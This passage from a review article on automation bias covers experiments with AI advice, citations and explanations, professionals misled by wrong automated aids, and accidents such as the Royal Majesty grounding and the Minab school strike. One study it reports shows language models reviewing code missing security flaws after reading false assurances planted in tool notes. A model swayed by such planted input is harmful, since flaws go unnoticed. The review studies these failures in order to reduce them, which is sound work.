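|---|---|
| No sources offered | 80.5% |
| Sources offered but not opened | 75.8% |
| At least one source opened | 63.0% |

People who open sources may be more careful in other ways, so the 13-point gap between the last two rows could overstate the benefit of reading sources. Even if reading explained the whole gap, getting everyone to open a source would lower the overall rate of accepting the wrong answer only from about 73% to 63%. Most people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer, so low use of the links is a smaller part of the problem than it appears.

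The pages may explain some of this. They were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate, but the researchers found them by asking Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct and then picking three of its five to ten sources at random. A given page might not have contained the sentence that settled the question, and a reader might have missed it if it did. Checking was also slow: participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not. In the checking inequality, a link leaves *c* high, and *d* depends on what the reader finds on the linked page.

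Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants could see this without clicking anything. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at roughly half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. With only three such questions, something else about them may have caused part of the difference. But a commission error rate of 70%, with the contradiction in the same paragraph as the advice, suggests that many people were not looking for mistakes.

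### When the source doesn't support the answer

A link can also reassure people who don't follow it. In the Theta experiment, several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had departed from the AI's answer when it offered no sources. Sources reduced errors of commission, but when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, they also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%.

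This reassurance is dangerous when the link is worthless. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) had people ask a chatbot questions and gave them answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The study measured trust rather than acceptance of wrong answers, and people who already had doubts may have been the ones who checked. Still, the result fits the comments about Theta. People seem to treat a citation partly as a sign of quality, and they have to open it to find out whether it is relevant.

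A random citation is also the easiest case, because people can spot it at a glance. It is harder to notice when a page on the right subject says something slightly different from the answer. In the Theta experiment, 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the AI when its answer conflicted with a source. These reports are encouraging, but they cover only the conflicts people noticed.

The same problem could arise on a control panel. Labeling a leak warning "Source: flow sensor" makes it look better documented, but the operator learns nothing about whether the sensor is working. A label that reads "No new reading since engine start" lets the operator see the decisive fact without opening anything. The provenance information displayed at first glance may therefore matter more than the completeness of the full record.

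### Passages beside the answer

One way to make a source easier to use is to find the relevant part for the reader. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared this with two alternatives. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study of capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta.

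Participants clicked a button beside each answer to see the supporting information. One group saw the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that an ordinary search algorithm picked as the best match for the answer's wording. The last group saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| Supporting information | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
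|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the two before them. If *r* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones, then

answers accepted = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

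Subtracting the second line from the first gives *w* = (answers accepted − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. The results are approximate because the 30% was an average.

The explanations more than doubled the commission error rate, yet overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups (*p* = 0.08). People with explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which offset most of their additional errors in the overall score. Irons and colleagues confirmed that this group was significantly worse than each of the others at spotting wrong answers.

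The instructions told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers used the same language model, GPT-OSS:20B, to extract the answers and write the explanations, and their prompt asked it to justify whatever answer it received. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. The other explanations put participants in much the same position as an operator who hears two alarms triggered by the same sensor, except that they had been told the second source was independent. Participants rated the explanations as no less trustworthy than the article itself. Telling them that the same AI had been asked to defend the answer might have made them more careful. This would be easy to test, since only the label would have to change.

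These results come from people who had opened the evidence. Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's judgements on an article if the person never opened its full text or, in the other two groups, looked up the support for fewer than four of the five answers. They also replaced anyone who fell short in this way on two or more articles. Checking was the participants' entire task, whereas Theta's users were trying to answer questions and could treat checking as optional. The rates of 19% and 26% are therefore probably close to the best that non-experts would achieve with such displays, and they don't measure how many people would click the button at work.

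The passages seem to have made people stricter in general. The group that saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers but also rejected the most right ones, especially when the answer was a list or a summary whose support might be scattered across the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected what they couldn't confirm. Taken at face value, the results mean that the passages do less total harm than the whole article if an error of commission is more than about twice as bad as a wrongful rejection. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, an error of commission would have to be about nine times as bad, because there would be many more right answers to reject. When an aid is reliable, a display that omits some of the supporting evidence can easily do more harm than good.

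Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, put language models in the operator's place. The models judged whether pieces of code had security flaws, using notes from a separate code-analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safety check. In a replication with seven models, these false assurances caused four to miss significantly more flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note, a form of provenance, did not help the one model tested this way, even though the line contradicted the note. It worked better to add a separate step in which the model compared each note with the code, and then to list the contradicted notes in its final prompt. On new examples with false assurances, this raised the share of flaws the model found from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.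 Language models are not people, so the study is at most a reason to test whether human operators also do better when checking the evidence is a separate task from making the decision.

### Several reports, one source

A dependency display can reduce errors of commission only if people discount agreement that comes from a shared source, and psychologists have found that they often don't. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had participants read several reports that reached the same conclusion. The reports drew either on separate primary sources or on a single shared one. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even right after they had said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

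Those participants could see the provenance and accepted the principle, but did not apply it. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, offer an explanation. They found the illusion when participants could not be sure that the supposedly separate sources were independent. When the researchers made that independence clear, participants gave more weight to a conclusion with several sources than to one with a single repeated source.

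This suggests that a dependency display should show which sources are independent as clearly as it shows which are dependent. If the panel only marks the two leak alarms as sharing a sensor, the operator may still not know how much a float gauge would add. Labels reading "two alarms, one sensor" and "float gauge, separate sensor" let the operator compare the sources without tracing lines across a diagram while the alarm sounds.

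People's reports are an imperfect comparison for instrument readings. Someone who repeats a source has usually chosen to, which is slight evidence that they found it credible, whereas software passes on a sensor's value whatever it is. Ignoring a shared source is therefore a worse mistake with instruments than with newspaper articles. Engineers and pilots may understand this better than participants in a psychology experiment, but that needs testing.

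Software can also do the discounting. In *Truth, Lies, and Data*, Schaffer, Abdelzaher and colleagues asked 285 online workers to answer four questions about relief work after an invented earthquake, using more than 400 messages. Half of the workers also saw a credibility score for each message. The scoring program gave more credit to claims that several sources supported, but reduced that credit when the support came from a single social group, whose members may have been repeating a rumour.

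Showing the scores made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly. Those who got three or four right had used the scores 47% more than those who got two or fewer, but the paper reports the *p*-value for this comparison as 0.0463 in one place and 0.463 in another. Only the first value would be evidence of a link, and the evidence would be modest. Even a real link might not mean that the scores helped, because diligent workers may both use every available tool more and answer more questions correctly. Schaffer and colleagues also did not record how often people believed false messages, so the study is only loosely relevant to errors of commission.

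With a score of this kind, operators don't have to weigh the evidence themselves, which participants in the consensus experiments did badly, but the score is another piece of automated advice. An operator who sees a low score can't tell whether the claim has a shared source, an unreliable one or too few sources. If the program has the dependencies wrong, the score will be wrong too, and the operator won't be able to notice.

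Operators also have to judge how far a fault spreads. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, had people track a moving target in a simulated flight while they monitored several gauges with the help of automated aids. Some aids were perfectly reliable and others were not. People treated a perfect aid much like the unreliable aids beside it, as if they were all one system, rather than judging each aid on its own record. Keller and Rice call this system-wide trust.

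Treating the aids as one system is reasonable if they share a sensor or a power supply, because a failure in one may mean the others are faulty too. If they share nothing, treating them as one system leads people to doubt sound advice and makes them more likely to reject it. The opposite mistake, trusting a faulty aid because the other aids work well, would lead to errors of commission. A dependency display could help prevent both mistakes by showing which other outputs a fault does and does not affect.

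## Studies of pilots, clinicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public, who had little practice and little at stake. Professionals such as airline captains and radiologists know what the readings mean, have seen machines fail and are responsible for the outcome. Experience seems to protect them to some extent, but in realistic simulations professionals have still followed wrong advice that their own instruments or senses contradicted.

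### A false fire warning

Mosier and Skitka's research group tested commercial pilots as well as students. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the crew alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway.

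In a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The shutdowns are therefore hard to explain by ignorance or by a belief that shutting down the engine was the cautious choice.

The pilots' memories suggest another explanation. When they described their decisions, they tended to remember cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who thinks a temperature reading confirmed the fire believes he has met the standard he set in the questionnaire. Expertise might contribute to this mistake, because someone who knows what an engine fire looks like can fill in the missing parts. Manzey's students made a similar error when they remembered a normal nitrogen flow that matched the aid's wrong diagnosis. But the pilots gave their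 accounts afterwards, so they may have seen the instruments correctly, or not looked at them at all, and filled in the details later.

All the pilots had the alerting system, so there is no baseline for how many would have shut down the engine without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that allows a rough comparison. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically.

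The researchers also tested whether pilots would check more if they had to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Airline pilots are already used to being responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may not have added much. Kupfer and colleagues' reminder of personal responsibility similarly failed with people choosing job applicants. However, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors, and students showed the same pattern. This is only a correlation, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

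### Ice that pilots could feel

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots who got wrong information about ice from an aid but could also feel the aircraft shaking, which is much harder to overlook than a gauge. Ice can make an aircraft stall by disrupting the airflow over either the wings or the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses. If the wings stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, but if the tailplane stalls, the pilot pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps. Shaking in the airframe suggests a wing stall, and shaking in the controls suggests a tailplane stall.

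Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced these sensations. Eight approaches involved ice on the wings, eight ice on the tailplane and four no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing the aid, report that its information was right 70% of the time.

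Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Pilots with an aid stalled in 18% of cases when its information was right and 89% when it was wrong. The unaided pilots felt the same shaking, so the physical cues were good enough to prevent most stalls. This shows that the wrong information, not the difficulty of the task, caused the extra stalls. The groups were small, so the percentages are imprecise, but a rise from 30% to 89% is very large.

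These figures also imply that the pilots would have stalled less often without the aid. With information that was right 70% of the time, they would stall in 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39% of cases. At the same stall rates, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for them to do as well as unaided pilots. Pilots might trust a more accurate aid more and so stall more often when it was wrong, but even if they stalled every time it was wrong, the break-even accuracy would rise only to about 85%.

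Wrong information did the most harm when it came from a command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Unlike an instruction to pull up, a report of ice on the tailplane leaves the pilot to work out what to do, and the pilot may notice while doing so that the shaking doesn't fit. Manzey and colleagues found no clear difference between an aid that only diagnosed faults and one that also recommended repairs, but their students did not have to recover an aircraft within seconds. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays are generally preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues thought command displays might be better when a pilot has to respond immediately, even at the risk of sometimes taking the wrong action.

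The effect of familiarity suggests that general flying experience is not enough. When the project surveyed regional airline pilots, the 386 who replied showed gaps and misconceptions in their knowledge of icing. Of these, 93% detected ice mainly by looking for it, although pilots can't see the tailplane. Only about 6% of the pilots surveyed replied, so the true figures may differ. Still, a pilot with thousands of flying hours may have very little experience of tailplane ice, and may not know what the shaking means well enough to overrule a computer.

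McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 15 instructor pilots the updated confidence display described earlier and compared them with 15 who knew only the icing aid's overall reliability. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. The pilots with updates stalled significantly less often and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

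Those reversals show that an error of commission can sometimes be corrected. After each action, the pilot can observe how the aircraft behaves, and a low confidence reading may help the pilot interpret that behaviour. Without the reading, the pilot might think the shaking continues only because the correct response needs more time. An updated confidence display would be less useful to someone who has just approved an irreversible action.

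The experiment had no group without an aid, a serious omission because the earlier aid had left pilots worse off overall. It shows that updated confidence is better than a single reliability figure, but not that pilots did better with the updated display than they would have done alone. The benefit also came from telling pilots when to doubt the aid. Dorneich and colleagues instead let airline pilots see more of an aid's processing, and found that the pilots still had difficulty detecting poor information.

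### Experience and the mammogram

Radiologists normally have the raw data in front of them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to use the standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, and showed them a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The results are now often cited in discussions of automation bias in medicine.

| Correct ratings | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference |
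|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Very experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was right, but nearly 26 points more accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy would mostly hide this pattern. If the AI were right 90% of the time and radiologists responded to it the same way, the inexperienced group would be 74% accurate and the very experienced group 79%. A hospital that compared only these totals might conclude that junior staff could safely do the work with an AI.

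Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But not all of these were errors of commission, since a radiologist can reject a wrong rating and choose another wrong one. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with radiologists working alone. If the very experienced group would have got 70% right unaided, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 points and right ones raised it by 12. Without that baseline, the table overstates the harm from wrong suggestions.

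*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weaker designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. However, the effect in the mammography experiment was so large that the main doubt is how large it would be in ordinary practice, rather than whether wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists.

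More experienced pathology experts also relied less on AI when estimating the percentage of tumour cells in images. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice, in which 1 means fully adopting the AI's estimate. The average was 0.51. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), or 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups. Only two of the 28 experts had under 5 years' experience, so the estimate for that group depends heavily on the trend among the others.

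People can rely less on AI without judging better. In the endoscopy study, experts were more likely than novices to abandon correct decisions that the AI supported. The mammography results are better evidence that experience improves judgement, since the very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions and no worse with right ones.

Using an aid for a long time may also erode the skill needed to catch its errors. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken unaided performance. A before-and-after comparison alone can't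 establish that AI use caused the decline, because the patients or the workload may have changed too. If the effect is real, a radiologist with 20 years' experience, the last ten with an AI, may be less able to catch its errors than the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment.

### Pathologists against the clock

Professionals often know how to check advice but lack the time. Rosbach and colleagues gave experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. The experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 19 of 280 assisted estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing of the tumour.

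Time pressure increased how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimate, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54. After harmful changes of mind, their estimates were also further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. However, there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference between 28 and 19 points could easily be due to chance. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI is stronger (*p* = 0.017), but it covers right and wrong advice together.

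The AI also reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Relying more on advice under time pressure may therefore be sensible overall, even though it means accepting some wrong advice.

Alongside the AI's estimate, the screen marked the cells that the AI had detected and showed example images to explain its reasoning. An expert could in principle notice that the AI had mistaken inflamed tissue for tumour. But counting cells is too slow even for routine work, and the experts had a ten-second limit, so they had little time to check the markings. Everyone who saw the AI's estimate also saw the markings and example images, so the experiment can't show whether this extra information prevented errors. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the example images may have increased trust in the AI.

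### Doctors with a language model

Doctors reading a mammogram or a tissue sample have the evidence in a single image, but in general medicine they have to assemble it from symptoms, test results and the patient's history. In a randomised trial, wrong diagnostic advice from a language model still misled doctors trained in AI, according to Sánchez.

Van Zyl treats this trial as a clear demonstration of automation bias and extends the warning to psychologists. Sánchez's more cautious reading seems right about training. All the doctors in the trial had been trained, so the result shows that trained doctors are still susceptible to the bias, but not whether training reduced it. The content of the training probably matters, since Bahner's students learned to catch only the kind of failure they had seen.

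Doctors can also make too little use of a language model. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected good answers, or they may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did. Even if doctors seem reluctant to rely on AI, a hospital can't assume that they will make few errors of commission, because the same doctors may overrule right advice in one case and follow wrong advice in another.

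### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger, who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They analysed errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a visual guide.

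| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The percentages in the second row are low partly because they are shares of all decisions, including those where the advice was right. The third row comes from a statistical model that covers only decisions with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did.

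Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but a simpler explanation may be that the cadets were better at the task. In practice, the public scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so they could barely do the task even without time pressure. People who can't tell the aircraft apart are no less accurate on average if they switch to advice that is right half the time. The cadets had better reason to keep their first answers. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this advantage, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

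The study also reports that both groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44% of decisions for the cadets and 45% for the public. However, the researchers seem to have counted people as rejecting advice when they kept a correct answer that already agreed with it. About half the cadets' 516 decisions, or 258, would have come with right advice, and the researchers counted 229 of them as rejections. That is almost nine in ten, even though the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of their first answers probably agreed with the advice already. The result is therefore weak evidence that cadets are as averse to good advice as civilians.

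The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The researchers had made the advice equally accurate under both descriptions, so relying more on the better-tested adviser couldn't help the cadets here, though it would be sensible in the field. A description of past testing, like a provenance label, is useful only if it is related to whether the advice is right.

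### Planted errors and everyday ones

The aids in these studies failed far more often than most aids that professionals use. The icing aid was wrong 30% of the time, the advice given to cadets was wrong half the time, and the pathologists' AI was highly accurate on only about half the images. As in the laboratory, this may have made people more careful than they would be with a more reliable aid, though a more reliable aid would also give wrong advice less often.

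How the errors arise also matters. Dratsch and colleagues simulated their AI's suggestions, so they could attach a wrong rating to a mammogram that most radiologists would have read correctly. The pathologists used a working AI that made its own mistakes, often because the images came from collections it had not been trained on. Such errors may cluster on difficult images, where the experts are also unsure. The experts would then have fewer correct judgements to abandon, but would find it harder to recognise wrong advice. An error rate measured with planted mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with a real system, even if the two systems are equally accurate.

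Realistic tasks capture skills and pressures that experiments on students can't. A pilot in a moving simulator has to fly the aircraft while judging the advice, and brings years of habit. But experiments can remove information that professionals normally use. The pathologists had no clinical history and could not look at other slides from the same patient, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the pathologists may have worked less carefully than on a real case. In a clinic, a radiologist who is unsure about a suggested rating can compare the mammogram with last year's or call the patient back for another scan.

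## Deployed systems and accident reports

People studied while doing their normal jobs have their usual information, but researchers seldom know which automated advice was wrong. After a software fault at a child-protection hotline, researchers could tell which scores were wrong across nearly 12,000 cases. The hotline's staff could open the underlying records and seem to have corrected many of the wrong scores, though this is clearer for scores that were too low than for those that were too high. Accident reports describe people who checked wrong information against other information with the same fault and did not catch the error.

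### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the child is to be taken into care or reported again. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or higher, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

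The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could omit a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers did. The data covered 11,802 referrals in which workers had seen a score and were free to decide. Most of the scores were right or nearly right.

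Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated the same share of both groups. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was.

Acting on a score that was too high is closer to an error of commission, but the evidence on these scores is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had one. The gap between correctly and wrongly labelled cases must be more than nine points, because the 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases. Below the highest scores, workers showed no comparably clear tendency to correct scores that were too high.

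The label was wrong about the score, but what the caller described may still have deserved an investigation, so the 57% isn't a commission error rate like those in the experiments. Workers investigated about 45% of all cases both before and after they had the tool. If they would have investigated the same share of the wrongly labelled cases without a label, the label added about 12 percentage points, and some of that may reflect the trouble of getting a supervisor's approval.

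The study can't show that access to the records protected the workers, because all of them had it. They had also heard the calls, so a worker who ignored both the score and the records would still have investigated more of the high-risk cases if callers described worse things in them. Workers did not ignore the tool altogether, since the share of cases deserving a mandatory label that they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. But the study has no record of which files they opened. The workers had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after the tool's introduction would do as well.

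Access to the records is still a plausible explanation. They contained the family's correct history even when the tool's query returned a zero, so the error in the score did not affect the evidence workers could check it against. This could also explain why workers corrected low scores more clearly. A file full of past investigations plainly contradicts a low score, but there may be no specific record that contradicts a score that is too high.

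The tool displayed only the score, not its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led workers to trust that summary and stop opening the original records. The second possibility is a concern for designers because a panel of inputs would have repeated the false zeros.

People may also resist whichever mistake seems worse to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Call workers who fear leaving a child in danger would have a similar reason to question low scores more than high ones.

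### The Royal Majesty's lost satellite signal

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were about 17 nautical miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes in detail how one hidden dependency can defeat several checks.

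About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

The receiver still labeled its data as GPS, but it set a status marker to "invalid". Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would read this marker. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields or an unchanging position, and had not programmed the autopilot to read the marker. The autopilot therefore treated the estimate as a satellite position. For the next 33 hours it kept the estimated position on the planned route while the wind and sea carried the ship west.

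The receiver did give a warning, chirping for one second and then displaying "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) in small letters. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its switch for an external alarm. The console still showed a map with the ship on its planned track. The watch officers knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, but all testified that they had not seen either during the voyage.

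Most of the checks on the bridge relied on the same faulty position:

| Check | Source of its information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position alarm | GPS receiver and the autopilot's own estimate | Silent |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | GPS receiver | On track |
| Captain's visits to the bridge | Paper chart and console map | On track |
| Identifying the first buoy | Radar, interpreted using the GPS position | Probably the wrong buoy |
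| Loran-C, a separate navigation receiver | Radio stations on land | Correct position when the crew checked it after the grounding |
| Depth alarm | Echo sounder | Silent, because it was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |

The position alarm was the most misleading of these. It sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. It had often worked when poor reception made the GPS position jump about, so the officers had some reason to rely on it, but this experience had not shown them which GPS faults it could not detect. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log and agreed almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound.

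The crew also passed the error on to one another. When the captain asked about the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, the chief officer said he had detected it on radar. He had seen a target where the GPS position led him to expect one, but it was probably a different buoy about 15 miles away. The second officer later told the captain that he had seen the next buoy, although he had not. He told investigators he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The captain therefore had two reported sightings that seemed to support the map, but both depended on the GPS receiver.

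Loran-C was the check most likely to expose the error. If the ship drifted steadily, the error grew by about half a mile an hour. Near Bermuda the two receivers normally differed by up to a mile, so comparing them in the first two hours might not have exposed the error. Near the American coast they should have agreed to within about 500 metres. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile, with Loran-C placing the ship to the southeast. His account is hard to reconcile with a steady drift, which by then would have put the ship about 14 miles off to the west. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two.

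The officers made an error of omission when they missed the failed signal, and something much like an error of commission when they kept following a wrong position on the map. A line on the main console reading "Estimated position, no satellite data since 12:52" would have addressed both errors. The receiver already had this information, but the display the officers used did not show it.

Even so, a better display might not have been enough. In the last two hours, lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes would not normally see, and then blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing, and might have disregarded a line of text too. The NTSB recommended measures that depend less on an officer's curiosity. Such systems should compare several independent position sources and alert the crew when they differ, and critical alarms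 should keep sounding until someone silences them.

### Confirming a target

Operators of automated weapons may have only seconds to check the information behind a recommendation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes three friendly-fire incidents involving the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system needed human approval to fire, and an operator approved an attack on a misidentified target.

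The Army's guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default, and critics described the training as rote drills. The system had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. All this encouraged operators to react quickly and trust the system. Operators could identify a target themselves from its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to a friend-or-foe signal, but the software used the same evidence. Given time, a person might interpret this evidence better than the software did, but would have had little independent information to check it against.

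The brief doesn't describe what the operators looked at before they approved the attacks. A later official review also attributed the attacks to the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software, so the case can't isolate the effect of any one display. It does illustrate that a human approval step may add little when an organisation has trained people to approve.

The US Navy's similar Aegis system leaves more of the judgement to its crews, but this has not prevented disaster either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported it as military and descending. This was not an error of commission, because the automated information was right, and training people to distrust a system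 can't prevent them from misreading it in this way.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that at least 123 children were killed. The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by 26 November 2026, so public accounts of what went wrong rely largely on anonymous officials.

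Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises the fullest of these accounts, an investigation by Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by about 2017, and a football field and bright paint the following year. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, the building was also reviewed in later years, but the database was not updated.

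The old classification then passed through Maven, a platform made by the software company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff select targets. The site became a recommended target for the first day, when US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

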